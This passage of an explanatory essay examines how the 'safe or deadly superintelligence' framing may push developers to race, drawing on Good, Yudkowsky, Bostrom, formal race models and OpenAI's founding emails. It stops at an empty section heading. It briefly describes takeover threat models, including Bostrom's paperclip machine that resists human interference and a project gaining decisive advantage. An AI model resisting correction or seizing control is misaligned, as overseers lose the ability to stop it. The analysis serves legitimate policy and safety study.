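# The "safe or unsafe superintelligence" framing and its effect on the AI race and on policy

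## What the framing says and where it came from

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several companies are trying to build it. Since about 2000, the people most worried about it have argued mainly over whether the system that gets built will be safe or will kill everyone, and in 2023 the question reached governments and front pages. Some critics think this framing makes matters worse. A developer who believes the outcome depends on the builder's caution, and who trusts their own caution more than anyone else's, has a reason to build it first.

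### The terms

Definitions of superintelligence vary a little. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the word common, meant an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes a system that can quickly learn to do far better than an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks. He excludes noughts and crosses, which humans already play about as well as possible, and treats poetry as a grey area because people disagree about what makes it "better".

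Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual work about as well as capable humans, which is less than superintelligence requires. Writers often don't separate the two because they expect AGI systems to do AI research, so that superintelligence would follow soon after.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Burden et al. call a system aligned when it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By this definition, a system that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Preventing it does not by itself make the world safe. Nielsen uses the term "AI control fallacy" for the mistaken assumption that having control over a superintelligence means being safe from it.

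The usual definition of framing comes from Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, and a university teaching page, *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, reproduces it. To frame something is to select some aspects of reality and make them more salient in a text, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. The safe-or-unsafe framing has the same four parts. Entman's own example was the cold war frame in American foreign news. A reporter using that frame can make one policy look natural without writing anything false, just by choosing which civil wars to cover and whom to blame for them.

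| Function | Cold war frame in American news | Safe-or-unsafe framing of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Certain civil wars abroad | A superintelligence that humans cannot control |
| Cause | Communist rebels | Builders who do not know how to align it, or do not take the trouble |
| Judgement | Atheistic aggression | Careful builders act responsibly, careless ones endanger everybody |
| Remedy | American support for the other side | Alignment research, with careful people in the lead |

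The remedy is the part of the framing that follows least from the others. Someone who accepts the problem, the cause and the judgement can just as well conclude that nobody should build superintelligence.

Under this framing, other matters get less attention, such as who has the right to decide whether to build a superintelligence and who would own it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that once people treat superintelligence as destiny, it becomes more urgent than democratic governance, planetary boundaries or corporate accountability. Its evidence includes funding figures, such as the $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research focused on alignment. That sum shows that alignment attracts funders, but not that the same funders would otherwise have paid for work on corporate accountability.

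### From Good to the statements of 2023

The statistician I. J. Good had already raised most of the safe-or-unsafe question in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and that an "explosion" would follow. It would end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

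Six years later, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opened with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good wanted such a machine soon, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the paper usually leave out both the opening sentence and the condition. Barrat also found a biographical note that Good wrote for an award in 1998 and never read aloud. In it Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would leave people unable to stop the machines from taking over.

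Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) turned the worry into a research programme. The year before, Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose mission was to build safe advanced AI. In the book-length paper, Yudkowsky asks whether the mind that researchers create will be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", and uses "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. Readers had to decide which project to back, assuming that some project would succeed.

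Yudkowsky used invented figures to warn against refusing all risk. Suppose one course carries a definite 20 percent risk of extinction, while another offers a 5 percent chance of avoiding the danger altogether and a 95 percent chance of facing a 90 percent risk. The second course has about an 86 percent chance of killing everyone (0.95 × 0.90), yet someone who finds every such risk equally unacceptable may prefer it for the 5 percent chance of avoiding the danger. He then rejected regulation and bans, and advised anyone who wants to influence technology to pick the one they like and try to accelerate it. The paper, one of the founding texts of the field, therefore contains an argument for building first alongside the question about safety.

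Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took the question to a general audience. Bostrom asked how to solve what he called the control problem before the first superintelligence existed. In his best-known example, a machine with the trivial goal of making paperclips converts the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and resists interference because it would mean fewer paperclips. He also argued that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a more intelligent machine would not be kinder by default. These arguments made a deadly superintelligence the expected result unless engineers found a way to make it safe. Burden et al. note that Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and that the publicity may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding.

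Two public statements followed in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs would not, the signatories wanted governments to step in. They asked whether society should develop minds that might replace humans, and said unelected technology leaders should not be the ones to decide. They already called the competition between labs a "dangerous race" (quoted in Salon, 2024).

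The second statement, from the Center for AI Safety in May, was a single sentence. Its signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In Entman's terms, the sentence contains a problem and a judgement but no cause or remedy. This is probably why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it together with people who wanted those companies to stop.

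Who was giving the warnings soon became an issue too. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) objected that technology leaders with enormous power over the conversation were boosting the doomsaying. That fairly describes some of the signatories, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

### What the question takes for granted

Anyone who makes "safe or deadly?" the leading question about AI, and expects the answer to guide action, usually assumes three things:

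- Somebody will build superintelligence.
- One system, or a few, will settle the outcome for everyone.
- The builder's care decides which outcome people get.

Critics tend to attribute all three to the whole tradition, and the texts don't quite bear that out.

Yudkowsky held in 2001 that somebody would build it. A year earlier, the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed that "we" should give up the most dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. He argued that even if most countries banned AI, computing power would keep growing, and AI would come within reach of the countries that ignored the ban, then of factions, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". In 1965 Good thought that humanity needed the machine, not that it was bound to come, and he arrived at something like inevitability only in the note of 1998. Bostrom wrote about what would follow if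 people built such a machine, and the signatories of the pause letter plainly believed that people could at least choose the pace, so readers who took inevitability from either source were adding their own assumption.

The idea that one system settles everything has better support in the sources. Good wrote that the *first* ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans needed to make. Yudkowsky argued that among many independent superintelligences, an aggressor would sooner or later appear and absorb everyone without perfect defences. He therefore thought the likely result was one system running underneath everything else, like an operating system, but he called this a personal opinion that new facts could overturn. Bostrom thought the outcome depended on how fast AI climbs from human level to far beyond it. If the climb takes only hours or days, the leading project probably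 gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If it is slow, several powers may end up sharing the world, a case Bostrom gave its own chapter. Nielsen rejects the assumption that one system settles everything and expects many superintelligences once the first one exists, in which case the care taken by whoever came first would not determine much.

All of these writers thought care mattered, but they meant different things by it. Yudkowsky mainly meant understanding. The paper predicts that making an AI Friendly would take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the work, so a careful project would be barely slower than a careless one. But Yudkowsky saw that with enough computing power, cruder methods would work as well as careful design, and a project that "cheated" would win. The outcome would then depend on the number of rivals as well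 as how careful they were, and humanity might come through with ten leading projects "but not a hundred". Bostrom also thought competition would make projects less careful, so he recommended that they collaborate.

To get from "the builder's care matters" to "so I should be the builder", one must also believe that one is more careful than one's rivals. Good did not make that claim, and neither did Bostrom or the 2023 signatories in their joint texts. Yudkowsky came close, since the institute had launched its own Friendly AI project. But the institute later gave up trying to create advanced AI and turned to the dangers (Burden et al. cannot say exactly when), and Yudkowsky has called most of the work from before 2002 obsolete. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, argues for stopping, so he has reversed his remedy after a quarter of a century on the same question.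 The framing therefore does not logically commit people to a race, whatever its other effects on them.

### Inevitability and China

Two further claims often travel with the framing, and both can push people towards a race without any help from it.

One is that superintelligence is inevitable. This is listed above as an assumption, but people can drop it and keep the rest of the framing. In a post that *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* quotes, the physicist Max Tegmark divides people who identify with AI safety into two camps. One camp says that superintelligence is coming anyway, because of capitalism, missing regulation or China, so their company or country had better build it first. The other says "Don't race to superintelligence". Both camps think that an unsafe superintelligence would be a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether anyone can prevent superintelligence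 from being built. The belief that it is inevitable may therefore be the main reason members of the first camp race.

The claim itself can also be challenged. Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that the number of possible technologies grows exponentially as knowledge advances, so people will only ever invent a tiny fraction of them, and their institutions and ideas affect which ones. This is a good argument against the idea that technological progress in general is inevitable, but a weaker one against the idea that a particular technology will arrive when several rich companies are already spending heavily to develop it.

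The other claim is that the United States must beat China to advanced AI. An official can believe this for economic or military reasons without thinking about machines escaping control, so dropping the safe-or-deadly question would change very little for that official. The legal scholars in Lawfare object to this way of talking because, they argue, most readers hear "race" and assume a finish line, which turns every policy choice into a zero-sum sprint.

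### The critics' thesis

The critics' thesis, in testable form, is that when people with the power to build, fund or regulate advanced AI adopt "will it be safe or deadly?" as their leading question, they speed up its development or accept weaker shared limits on it than they would have under a different question, given the same money, rivals and technology. Critics propose more than one way this could happen. Gregory argues in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* that the people most worried about safety become the ones who accelerate development. Salon gives the example of Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind who was also among the first to sign the pause letter. Nielsen argues that alignment research makes AI systems easier to sell and so brings superintelligence closer.

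Nobody can directly observe how the same people would act under a different question. Experiments come closest. The thesis would gain support if people randomly assigned to read about AI as a choice between safe and deadly then chose faster development than people who read another account of the same technology. Cases of developers who sped up after accepting the framing, while their finances and competitors stayed the same, would also support it.

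Several findings would count against it. One is that developers who dismiss the danger race just as hard. Meta is an obvious test case, because it spent heavily on AI while Yann LeCun, for years its chief AI scientist, publicly rejected the idea that AI threatens humanity. Another is that people who adopt the framing mostly come to favour delay, as the signatories of the pause letter did. A third is that the founders of the leading companies had a related belief in mind instead. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* finds in the early writings of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic a conviction that AI is winner-take-all and that the great threat is an adversary who dominates first. Someone with that fear would want to win even if every superintelligence were certain to obey its owner.

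Founders' accounts of their motives need careful handling, because a person who stands to become very rich by building something has good reason to describe the project as a precaution. An account written in private, before there was much money in the field, is far better evidence than a press release.

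## How the question becomes a reason to build first

The argument for building first has three premises and a conclusion. Several founders of leading AI companies have reasoned roughly this way:

1. Someone will build it, whatever I do.
2. The builder's care decides whether people survive.
3. I am more careful than my rivals.
4. So I should build it first.

The premise about being more careful is a judgement about oneself and one's competitors. It is not part of the safe-or-unsafe framing, and no theory of AI can establish it.

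The argument needs all three premises. If nobody else is going to build superintelligence, even a very careful builder creates a new danger. If care does not decide the outcome, it hardly matters who goes first. Care would not decide it if nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, or if many others follow soon after the first, as Nielsen expects. And if the builder is no more careful than its rivals, the world gains nothing by its going first.

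The conclusion can be false even if all three premises are true. If I join the race, I may make everybody hurry. My carefulness may also be more useful elsewhere, such as in safety research that I give to whoever is ahead.

### When joining the race lowers the risk

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the argument demands. Suppose a developer wants only to avoid a catastrophe and ignores profit, fame and the benefits of AI. Let p be the chance that a rival builds superintelligence anyway, and q the developer's chance of winning if both try. Let r_own and r_rival be the chances of catastrophe when each builds without hurrying, and m the factor by which racing multiplies those risks. Joining the race lowers the danger if

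p·m·[q·r_own + (1−q)·r_rival] + (1−p)·r_own < p·r_rival

The left side is the risk if the developer joins. Either the rival also builds and they race, or the rival never builds and the developer builds alone without rushing. The right side is the risk if the developer stays out, which is the chance that the rival builds times the chance that the rival's system goes wrong.

Say the developer puts their own risk at 20 percent and the rival's at 40 percent, with an even chance of winning.

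| Chance that the rival builds anyway | Effect of racing on risk | Risk if the developer stays out | Risk if the developer joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 40% | 30% |
| 100% | Up by a third | 40% | 40% |
| 100% | Up by half | 40% | 45% |
| 67% | None | 27% | 27% |
| 50% | None | 20% | 25% |

The top row shows the calculation that makes joining look like a public service. Joining no longer helps once racing raises the risk by a third (m = 4/3), or once the chance that the rival builds anyway falls to two thirds. The more racing raises the risk, the more likely the rival must be to build anyway for joining to help. If racing raises the risk by only a fifth, that likelihood must be above 83 percent.

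For a developer who probably won't win, a much smaller increase in risk from racing is enough to make joining the race harmful. If the developer has a 10 percent chance of beating a rival who is certain to build, joining does harm once racing raises the risk by a little over 5 percent.

If the developer is exactly as careful as the rival, the condition simplifies to p·(2−m) > 1. No permitted values satisfy it, because p cannot exceed 1 and racing presumably doesn't make anyone safer. So for a person who cares only about catastrophe, the case for joining depends entirely on believing they are more careful than the rival.

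Two rivals can both hold that belief, though at most one can be right. Suppose two labs are equally likely to win a race, and each would carry a true risk of 30 percent if it built without racing. Each lab's leaders put their own risk at 20 percent and the other lab's at 40, and they forget that racing makes both less careful. Both labs join, and the staff of each think they have cut the danger from 40 percent to 30. The risk would have been 30 percent if either lab had built alone, but if racing raises it by half, it is now 45 percent.

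The arithmetic also assumes that the developer cannot change p. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race, a point that the "Manhattan Trap" argument applies to states. In the example, if the rival is certain to build when the developer joins the race but less than 75 percent likely to build otherwise, staying out is safer, even if hurrying does no harm.

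Nobody has measured m. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a calibrated illustration of how large the effect of speed might be. In it, three labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4 percent. These are not estimates of the real danger, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose 75 percent as the upper end of a range. Gan also compares a race with a coordinated slowdown, whereas m compares a race with a single unhurried builder. But if the real effect of speed is anything like this large, a factor of 1.5 is modest.

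Gan also finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. A developer already in the race can fairly cite this as a reason not to slow down alone, but it gives an outsider no reason to join.

### How competition wears down care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of such a race, which is in effect a theory of where m comes from. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds first. The winner's AI works with probability s, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0,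 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so a team with e = 1 would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In one case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the expected gain is s·e·ε/µ. But each of the n teams had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds risk, which lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(e·n), or at full safety if that number is above 1.

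With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the safety level is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams and the same values of µ and e, it is 80 percent. If there are two teams and e is 0.5 instead, the chance of disaster falls to zero.

In this example, the risk with two teams rises from 50 percent to 67 percent if each team knows its own capability, or if everyone knows everyone's. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues present this as an information hazard, a case where people would be safer not knowing something.

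Every team in this race fully understands the danger and would take every precaution if it had no rivals. The teams cut corners because they don't want to lose. So a developer who is careful when working alone can't assume they will stay careful after joining the race.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, replaced the calculating teams with a population of developers who copy whoever is doing best. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones but may lose all their winnings in an accident. When the finish is near, developers are all better off if everyone is safe, provided the chance of an accident exceeds 1 − 1/s. But safe conduct spreads only if that chance exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If cutting corners makes developers 50 percent faster, those thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between the two, unsafe conduct spreads through copying and leaves all the developers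 worse off. Above 78 percent, safe conduct spreads without regulation.

The thresholds stay the same when the competitors share the damage. But the worst outcome for anyone in this model is getting nothing from the race, which is more like bankruptcy than extinction.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms that weigh expected gains and losses. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed. A firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has negative expected value, but the firms still race.

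In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The premise that someone will build it therefore influences even people who don't claim to be more careful than anyone else. The study also finds that if one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors slow down too, which challenges developers' claim that they cannot slow down.

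### Why fear may not slow anybody down

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws the bleakest conclusion from this kind of reasoning. Two players are close to deploying AGI, which is worth V to whoever controls it. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AGI is aligned, and otherwise both players suffer a ruin of size D. In a winner-takes-all race the payoffs are:

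- Leader: πV − (1−π)D − I
- Follower: −(1−π)D

The ruin appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however terrible the ruin would be. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

A player who asked whether deployment was worthwhile at all would wait much longer, until the value of AGI, V, exceeded [I + (1−π)D]/π. With a deployment cost (I) of 1, a loss from ruin (D) of 10 and a 70 percent chance of alignment (π), the players deploy once AGI is worth 1.4, though each expects a loss until it is worth 5.7. If the loss from ruin is 100, the second threshold rises to 44 and the first stays at 1.4. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A limited AI disaster that made everyone fear a larger one would not slow this race, because it would raise only the second threshold.

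The result depends on the winner taking everything. If the follower received half the prize, nobody would have any reason to go first.

So far the two players are equally careful. Tan then lets each believe that its own AGI is more likely to be aligned than the rival's, so the ruin no longer cancels out. The advantage of leading grows by D·(π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the saviour premium. With the risks from the earlier example (20 percent for oneself, 40 percent for the rival) and a deployment cost of 1, a player who ignores the ruin deploys once AGI is worth at least 1.25. If D, the loss from ruin, is 4, that threshold drops to 0.25. If D is more than 5, the player would deploy even a worthless AGI to keep the rival from going first.

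This is the critics' thesis at its strongest, that the more a person fears catastrophe, the sooner they build. But Tan's premium is a special case of the earlier decision rule, with every uncertain quantity set to the value that most favors building first. In that case, the rival is certain to deploy, the first mover is certain to win, and moving first doesn't affect either side's safety.

### Whether a shared danger can stop a race

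Other models contradict Tan by finding that a large enough danger does give rivals a reason to stop. A simple game in Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) shows where they disagree. Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the risks of their work, starts from the classic arms race. Weapons cost one unit, and whoever has more takes ten units from the other side. Each player does better by building, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

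Grace then adds an even chance that, if anyone builds, both players lose ten units in a catastrophe. If they survive, a sole builder takes ten from the other. One player's expected payoffs are now:

| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| I build | −6 | −1 |
| I do not build | −10 | 0 |

When each side does best by matching its rival, building if the rival builds and holding back if the rival holds back, the game is called a stag hunt. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only if they all help.

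If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the payoffs in the left-hand column become −51 and −55, and building is still better by exactly 4. This is Tan's cancellation effect. In the right-hand column the payoffs become −46 and 0, so holding back is now better by 46. A greater danger therefore has a large effect on a player who thinks the rival might stop, but none on one who is sure the rival will build. Tan's formula covers only the left-hand column, because it has no payoff for a world in which neither player deploys.

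Tan is open about this. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, lets players choose before the race begins, and by Tan's account finds that cooperation becomes stable once the cost of misalignment exceeds the first mover's advantage. Tan instead assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival accelerates by default. That may describe the last days before a deployment, but it seems a poor description of the years before, when developers repeatedly decide how much to spend on the next system and can see at least some of what the others are doing.

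*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a formula for how large the danger must be before building alone is worse than mutual restraint. If mutual restraint counts as zero, the chance of doom must exceed W/(W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad doom would be. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. It is 50 percent if W and D are equal, 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad.

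A commenter on the post replied that the person deciding whether to race may not see doom as so much worse than winning. For a leader who expects superintelligence to end ageing, winning could mean living more or less forever. Such a leader might race despite risks that nearly everyone else would refuse to take.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out similar thresholds for two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing none. The outcome depends on how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and the cost C of losing control, measured against a safe win worth 1. Four situations are possible:

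- *Preemption:* both states race.
- *Trust:* each will pause if it expects the other to.
- *Safe Harmony:* both pause, whatever they expect of each other.
- *Subversion:* the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

When two equally advanced states are in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the formulas give Preemption if C is below about 1.6, Trust if it is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony if it is higher. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, a mutual pause becomes stable at a C of about 0.8.

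The 15 percent figure is a judgement based on several surveys. In one survey of over 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, while median forecasts of extinction itself are often around 5 percent. If racing carried a 5 percent risk, the same formula would put the first threshold at 2.9 instead of 1.6. Roussel and colleagues also make pausing unusually attractive, because in their model two states that both pause still get a perfectly safe superintelligence. A government that expected a pause to mean no superintelligence for decades would give up more by pausing.

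Their results differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues partly because they allow for a catastrophe that is worse than defeat. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, a team with maximum enmity considers the two equally bad, so even a high risk of catastrophe does little to deter it.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that what rivals can see of each other also matters. In its model, two firms push a technology forward, and each advance raises the chance of a disaster that ends all profits for good. Either firm may stop at any time and keep the profits from what it has already built. While the danger is small, each firm does best to continue, regardless of what the other does. Eventually the technology reaches a point where the risk of another small advance outweighs the proportional gain in profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. If each firm sees immediately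 when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes past that point. A firm that stops there can count on its rival to stop too, because continuing alone would lower the rival's expected profit.

When firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, they may race until disaster is certain, because stopping brings no prompt response. The same can happen when each firm suspects that the other would never stop, and if that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can initially do harm, since it makes it easier for each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh mention that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if everyone else did. Two firms in that position would be in a stag hunt, and each would lack assurance that the other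 would slow down too.

The models thus reach different conclusions mostly because they start from different versions of the inference's first premise, that someone will build superintelligence. A developer who is certain of this is in the situation Tan's model describes, where fear changes nothing or makes matters worse. A developer who thinks rivals would stop if they saw others stopping has a reason to seek an agreement, and that reason gets stronger as the danger grows.

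### Grace's case against the arms race

Grace has argued for years that people call AI an "arms race" without checking whether the phrase fits. In a 2023 Time article, she compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully, but one of them thinks, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob", and may break the ice even if that is true.

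The objection Grace meets most often is that companies and countries plainly are racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she replies by distinguishing what people do from what is in their interest. She imagines several cities, each rushing to haul a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies haul in theirs, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The other cities' hurry is not evidence of what is inside. This distinction matters because developers cite the race to justify imposing risks on other people and to argue that asking rivals to stop is pointless.

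In Grace's fuller model, each side divides its effort between capability and safety, and some of one side's safety work also protects the other. She gives an example in which investing fully in safety is the best choice, even though the conditions seem to favor racing. An unaligned AGI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts nothing into safety and is more likely to misuse a success. A player who invests fully in safety gives up all chance of winning, but half of that safety work carries over to the rival. On these numbers, bringing the likely winner halfway to safety does more good than a 50 percent chance of winning without any safety work.

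Grace's example directly challenges the step from "I am more careful" to "I should build first", because a careful person can improve the outcome through somebody else's project. But the example depends on rivals using safety research that they did not pay for, and Grace admits that her models are probably not very good. She claims only that whether to hurry depends on many uncertain quantities, and that intuition is a poor way to weigh them.

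Grace also disputes the premise that someone will build superintelligence. People often hold back valuable technologies out of caution or for ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed half a million people a year worldwide. Countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though they have no explicit agreement to avoid them and modification might make them more competitive. Like Nielsen's case against inevitability, these examples are less persuasive when applied to a particular technology that companies are already hurrying to build. The strep vaccine also differs from superintelligence because no government feared that a rival would defeat it by developing the vaccine first.

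AI may still be an arms race for some people. Grace points out in Time that it may not matter much to most of us whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it can matter enormously to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. The decision rule at the start leaves out such rewards. If they are included, a developer could find it worthwhile to join the race even while knowing that this raises the risk for everybody, and its talk of being more careful would then be an excuse.

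### Where the beliefs come from

Every number in the decision rule is someone's opinion, and the models include very little about how people form those opinions. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly how dangerous each advance is. Roussel and colleagues treat how bad it would be to lose control as an objective fact, the same for both states, and leave differing beliefs about it to future work. They also treat each state as a single decision-maker, though they note that a governing party facing an election every few years may want something other than the country's long-term good.

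This omission matters because developers' errors in these beliefs do not cancel out. Suppose ten groups could start an AI company and none should. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of overrating its own care badly enough to go ahead, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will. The companies that exist would then be the ones whose founders made the mistake. Nick Bostrom and two co-authors described this pattern in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse, and Tan uses it to explain the saviour premium.

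The models also imply opposite effects from further warnings. Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly recognise the danger. They cite the expert statements of 2023 and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and conclude that a stable pause may be closer than most people assume. A government gives up little by signing a declaration, so the signatures are weak evidence of what it would give up. In Tan's model, the same warnings would enlarge the saviour premium and speed up anyone who believes they are the safer builder. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the people who hear the warnings also think that their rivals are reckless and bound to go ahead.

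Han and colleagues wrote in 2019 that rhetoric about the race and about how near AGI is might strongly affect the race's outcome, but left this question to future work. Tan's model comes closest to addressing it, since each player can think itself safer than the other. However, Tan assumes this belief and does not model how players form it.

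## How the belief helped found the leading AI companies

Formal models of the race take developers' beliefs as given, so evidence of whether real founders argued from "this could kill everyone" to "we should build it ourselves" has to come from what they wrote at the time. Founders of DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015), Anthropic (2021) and Safe Superintelligence (2024) said they feared superintelligence. The evidence is best for OpenAI, because a lawsuit between its founders made years of their private emails public.

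### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind with the explicit goal of creating AGI, when few investors took the idea seriously. They got their first money from people close to Yudkowsky. The philosopher Émile Torres recounts in Salon that Hassabis and Legg spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky had founded with the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Afterwards, Hassabis followed Thiel back to his mansion and asked for money, and Thiel offered $1.85 million. Tallinn invested the next year. Landau-Taylor (2025) adds in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that Thiel also donated to Yudkowsky's institute.

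In 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind to build AGI, Legg wrote on LessWrong that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century". The remark doesn't explain why he co-founded the company. People can fear a technology and still build it out of curiosity, for money, or because they expect it to cure diseases. There was also hardly a race to win in 2010, so an argument about careless rivals would have had little force. But people worried about AGI did fund DeepMind, the first company of this kind.

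Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and from then on anyone who distrusted Google had a rival to fear.

### OpenAI's founding emails

In 2024, Elon Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission on which the three men had founded OpenAI. The emails became public through the lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it, so both sides helped choose which ones were released. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles them in order online.

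The first is from 25 May 2015, when Altman ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator. He told Musk he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He said that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation.

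Altman wrote this email privately, before the project had a name, staff or money. He assumed that someone would build the technology and concluded that one should build it first. He did not argue that his project would be more careful than Google's, and he seems to have thought he didn't need to.

A month later Altman described the project in more detail. The lab would build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", which seemed to him the safest version of the future. Safety would be a "first-class requirement". Where it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people would decide, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates. Altman also wanted to release a letter on regulation, with a message about the constraints the world needs, but only after the project was under way. That order makes sense for someone who had already concluded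 that nobody can stop AI, since someone who thought rivals might hold back would have had a reason to release the letter first.

The founders did plan for caution. Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, lists an exhibit from October 2015 in which Altman proposes a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he wanted bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The same month, Musk explained why he would take time away from his other companies for the lab, writing that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief". Critics object to an inference very close to this one. Musk could have acted on the same belief by funding independent safety research or campaigning for the regulation letter, but he went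 into the business of building AI.

### Which danger the founders had in mind

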